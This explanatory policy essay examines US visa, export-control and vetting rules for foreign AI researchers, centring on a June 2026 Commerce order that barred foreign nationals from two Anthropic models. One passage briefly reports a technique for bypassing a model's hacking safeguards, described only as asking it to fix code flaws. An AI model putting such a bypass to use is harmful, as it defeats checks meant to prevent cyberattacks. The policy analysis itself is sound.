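The oldest of these measures is a proclamation that Donald Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Joe Biden left it in place, and Ma called for its repeal in The Washington Post in November 2026. The rule targets a real risk, but it excludes people based on their university, regardless of what they did there.

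In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he talked of admitting 600,000. By then the State Department had revoked more than 6,000 student visas across all nationalities, mostly citing overstays and crimes. Students could reasonably conclude that the rules might change again before they graduated.

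The administration also proposed to cap student stays at four years, less time than most doctorates take, though students could apply for extensions. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18% of international students planning a doctorate and a career in the United States said they definitely would not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. People often say they would leave or stay away but don't. Kraus notes that early data for 2025 showed a smaller fall in foreign enrolment than some had predicted.

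The H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign professionals for several years. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 new visas a year, while universities are exempt from the cap. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, initially for twelve months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, but Judge Beryl Howell ruled in December 2025 that the president had the authority to charge the fee. The Chamber appealed, and other challenges went ahead in California and Massachusetts.

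Frontier labs can afford the fee, since some offer top researchers pay packages of more than $100 million. They can also often avoid it, because immigration officials said it would not apply to people changing status inside the country, such as new graduates of American universities. A university hiring a postdoctoral researcher from Beijing has neither advantage. So the fee probably harms the universities where future lab staff train more than it harms the labs.

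A separate change to the H-1B lottery favours applicants whose pay is high for their occupation. Kraus points out that this could rank a well-paid event planner above an early-career AI engineer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the change would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3%.

Green cards are the slowest step for people born in China. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the green cards issued each year in the main family and employment categories, so applicants born in China and India wait for years. The queue goes by birthplace, so a researcher born in Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the queue for China. Trump's Gold Card, which costs $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee, speeds up approval but does not lift the country limits.

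This queue creates a security risk. Until the green card arrives, the researcher remains a "foreign person" under export law and could lose the right to stay if she loses her job, which gives leverage to anyone who wants to pressure her. ITIF proposes a special H-1B category for AI researchers or a dedicated green-card route. Either would help more if it also exempted them from the country limits. Neither looked likely early in Trump's second term. David Sacks, his choice as AI adviser, said that no one on the AI team would work on immigration.

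### The case for restriction

Supporters of tighter rules argue that the United States is training its own competitors. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the national laboratories, a speaker described Chinese scientists who trained in the West, built careers in American labs and were then recruited back to China. Yang's career shows how this can happen without theft. He trained with some of the best researchers in the United States and legally took his skills home, which vetting and monitoring would not have prevented.

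ITIF (2025) called insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage and said recruitment programmes had used engineers at US firms to obtain trade secrets. The think tank still wants more visas for AI researchers, and would respond to the risk by spending more on security.

Another objection concerns American workers. In August 2026 OpenAI settled an investigation into how it advertised jobs when sponsoring employees for green cards. Employers generally have to check first whether US workers are available for the job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, OpenAI made applicants for these jobs apply by post, though it accepted applications for other jobs online. OpenAI denied discriminating. It and Statsig, which was accused of the same practice, agreed to pay $1.2 million and set aside up to $2 million for back pay.

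The law behind that case also limits what Luckey and Maguire want. It protects most green-card holders as well as citizens, so a lab that refused to hire noncitizens could break it unless a law or government contract required the policy.

On the evidence so far, the argument about training competitors is weaker than Yang's example makes it look. For each researcher in the 2019 sample who went to China, nearly nine stayed. Keeping out the whole group to stop someone like Yang would also keep out those who stay, and he might have built Moonshot without ever going to Pittsburgh. Kraus argues that visa policy can influence where talented people work, but not whether they exist. However, the high rate of staying describes people who came before 2019, and those arriving now have better jobs to go back to.

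### China's pull

China is trying to attract foreign scientists as well as bring its own home. It offers large research grants, runs recruitment programmes such as Qiming, and in October 2025 introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates. So far it has had little success with foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

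China's pull on Chinese researchers is much stronger. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described the shift as both push and pull, and credited a "formidable" domestic industry. Ten years ago an ambitious Tsinghua graduate had to leave China to work on the best models, but now she can do it in Beijing in her own language.

Beijing also restricts travel by AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. Chinese officials evidently also worry about people taking knowledge abroad, and the restrictions may deter some emigrants they want to win back from returning.

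DeepSeek shows how much China can now do with people it trained itself. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year. Stricter US visa rules would not have affected those who never left China. They might have denied useful experience to those who came to the United States, but they would also have removed any chance the country had of keeping them.

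## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The Pentagon complained about Anthropic's foreign staff three months before the Commerce Department restricted which models those employees could use. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

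Emil Michael defended the designation in a March 17 declaration, writing that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals to build its models and that Chinese staff added to the risk because they might have to obey China's intelligence law. He excused other labs, though they have foreign staff too. That exception is hard to defend on security grounds, because a Chinese engineer with parents in Shanghai faces the same pressure at OpenAI or Google. A lab with tighter controls could fairly claim to be safer, but because of those controls rather than its employees' nationality.

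Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in a sworn declaration that Anthropic personnel go through the government's security-clearance vetting, according to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*. He added that he knew of no other AI company where cleared staff built the models meant for classified systems. His description of the vetting can't apply to the whole workforce, since ordinary clearances are open only to US citizens. It is some evidence of who prepares the military's versions of Claude, but little evidence of who does the rest of Anthropic's research.

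Judge Rita Lin, who also handled the xAI cases, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She cites Michael's declaration on other points but never mentions foreign staff. By then the government was relying on a loss of "trust" in Anthropic, which she found was the only factor that set the company apart from other suppliers.

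Lin therefore left open whether Chinese staff made Anthropic a risk, though she recorded some facts that bear on it. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so officials apparently did not think then that its workforce disqualified it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each Claude model before they deploy it, and Anthropic cannot alter it afterwards. An employee who wanted to sabotage the military's copy would have to hide a flaw that those tests miss. But the tests do not stop an employee from stealing Anthropic's secrets.

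### Deemed exports and "is-informed" letters

US export rules also apply inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular items. Companies normally check published regulations to see whether they need a licence, but a requirement in a letter applies at once, without a public rule. In 2022, BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule.

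The June letter to Anthropic relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown doubted that these powers extended that far. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

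The remote-access argument is stronger for customers than for staff. Customers send questions to a model on Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights, but some employees handle weights and source code directly, which is much closer to an ordinary deemed export. If Commerce can control these models at all, an order limited to those employees might be easier to defend in court than the one it issued.

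### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 as a public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

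Lutnick justified the order by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic said it had reviewed the technique, which it described as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

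The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was, but neither account involves misconduct by an employee. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because the order covered all foreign nationals and made no exception for them. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thought it was a considerable leap from a risk of military-intelligence use to cutting off all foreign nationals, but one that officials had to make if they wanted the models offline.

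Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, supports the view that staff were not the target. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The requirement stayed in place for Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. If officials had mainly feared spies among Anthropic's staff, they would hardly have restored the staff's access to Mythos 5 first.

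Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Foreign employees had needed a licence for Mythos 5 for two weeks and for Fable 5 for eighteen days. NDTV, citing a New York Times report, said the order had caused alarm inside the company and that nearly a week after it arrived, many workers still had little idea why the government had issued it.

### How the labs responded

Foreign researchers had another reason to worry. Early in the drafting of the AI executive order that Trump signed on June 2, officials had floated limits on foreign employees' access to frontier models. The labs objected, and the idea did not reach the final text. The Information reported this after the Anthropic letter, and the Chinese financial journalist 董 summarised its account in *Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*.

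Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that the company had made a strong case to the government for hiring the best people from around the world. He called the situation hard to read, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI did not organise a joint defence with Anthropic, and its general counsel, Che Chang, told employees not to coordinate a response with contacts at other labs because antitrust rules applied.

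More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". He pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models.

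Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the government's concerns more sympathetically. He told The Information that officials worried particularly about Chinese citizens working on frontier models and wanted labs to have strong controls.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A ban of a few weeks probably did not do that by itself. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed through the China Initiative, which was a more serious threat. A permanent ban could have a much larger effect, because a researcher who cannot use her lab's best model cannot do much of her job.

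### Vetting by access

Khawam and Schnabel proposed the main alternative to a ban in Just Security in July 2026: labs should adopt technology control plans, which companies in other industries already use to manage deemed exports. A plan specifies who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS expects it to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training, management commitment and self-evaluation.

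In most industries, a log of who opened which file is enough. AI labs would have to record more, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains, for example if an engineer asks an unreleased model a question about weapons. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce.

The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm an employee could do with the access the job requires. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would go through a review of their foreign contacts. The review would cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' nationals or agents, and business ties there.

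The few people who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face checks modelled on those for a security clearance, including a detailed questionnaire, a review of their financial vulnerability and continued vetting after they start. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to focus on the dozens of people who know a key secret, but it does not require them to be citizens.

Reviewers who examine a researcher's contacts have to ask whether anyone has tried to use the relationship. For a researcher from Shanghai, "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals may mean phoning her mother every Sunday. If reviewers treat that as a warning sign, the system becomes, in effect, a nationality rule.

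### Why Chinese nationals remain the hard case

Even a perfect review would not exempt a lab from licensing. Existing exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A lab has to apply for a licence for each person and include a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. Until officials approve the application, the lab must keep that employee away from the controlled work.

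Arms regulations, which cover technical data about weapons, are stricter still, because the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as ordinary controlled technology or as weapons data. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to exclude some Chinese employees from work designed to draw out weapons information, such as certain biological and chemical tests. They would still let those employees use the models for other work.

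This would protect most jobs as long as the government controls particular outputs. It would fail if the government controlled access to the model itself, as it did in June, because then nearly every technical job would need a licence.

### Help from Washington and limits in California

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump issued a week before the Anthropic letter, could make vetting easier. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to secure the most advanced models, and lists help with personnel vetting as one form of assistance. The agencies know things about foreign intelligence services that no lab can find out. They could advise a lab on whether to give someone access without sharing that information.

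California law complicates some private vetting. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that commissions a background report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and get written permission, and the candidate can ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

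Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override these requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a spy who reads the report learns what investigators know. But the right to a copy lets an innocent person correct a mistake, and the case against Anming Hu showed that federal agents can make serious ones. If the government advises a lab to deny someone access without giving reasons, that person needs another way to appeal, perhaps to a reviewer who can see the secret evidence.

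### What employers may do under discrimination law

Federal law treats citizenship and national origin separately. The Immigration and Nationality Act, the law behind OpenAI's settlement over job advertisements, protects citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum from being rejected for a job over their citizenship status. It does not give that protection to people on temporary visas such as the H-1B. It also lets an employer prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen.

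Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, whatever visa the person holds. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that requiring US citizenship violates Title VII only if the purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A lab that refused all temporary visa holders would therefore run less risk under Title VII than one that refused only Chinese nationals. A lab that rejected Americans of Chinese descent would plainly break the law. Refusing all visa holders still carries legal risk, because courts in California have let noncitizens sue private employers under an 1866 civil rights law.

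Export controls don't give employers a general excuse to turn away non-citizens. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly rejecting refugees and people with asylum on the ground that export law required it. Export law has no such requirement, because its definition of a foreign person excludes both groups. The department dropped the case in 2025 under Trump, but the definition has not changed. A lab can hire someone who does count as a foreign person, but export law requires it to withhold controlled work until a licence arrives.

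### A nationality rule applied to the known cases

Accounts differ on the wording of the June order, which determines whether it covered green-card holders. Reuters and Anthropic describe a bar on "foreign nationals", but Just Security and Mayer Brown describe one on "foreign persons", which would not cover permanent residents. The difference may be small, because export officials have long used "foreign national" loosely for people whom the deemed-export rule covers. Since the letter relied on export law, it probably left green-card holders free to use the models, though Anthropic's shutdown affected them along with everyone else.

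That distinction matters when one applies possible rules to the employees whom prosecutors have charged at Google, OpenAI and Twitter.

| Employee | Status | Bar on Chinese nationals | Bar on all foreign nationals | Bar on "foreign persons" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese national | Covered | Covered | Covered unless he had a green card |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi citizen with a green card | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
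| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi citizen | Not covered | Covered | Covered unless he had a green card |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | US citizen | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Juries have convicted only two of the four, Ding and Abouammo. The broadest bar would cover three of the four, but it would also exclude every innocent foreign employee at every lab, including green-card holders. A bar that fits export law would not cover Alfozan, whose arrest did most to revive calls for restrictions. A bar on Chinese nationals, as the Pentagon's complaint would suggest, would cover only Ding.

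Vetting by access might have worked better on Ding, because a continuing review of business ties could have turned up his Chinese start-ups. It would probably have worked less well on Alfozan if the lab reviewed only foreign persons, because his green card would have exempted him. It might also have missed him if the lab put mid-level engineers in the lowest tier. Labs that adopt the system should therefore apply the closer checks to everyone with sensitive access, including citizens. That would also reduce the risk of a discrimination claim.

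### Rules since June

Khawam and Schnabel asked the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff, so that labs would not have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies. The main export rule Commerce has issued since then addresses access to computing power instead. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licences for data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also tightens controls on chip sales to countries including Malaysia and Singapore.

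The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by using computers in third countries. The rule addresses a gap in the export controls, but it does not settle whether a lab's Chinese engineers may work on its next model. The Commerce Department could still decide that in another letter.
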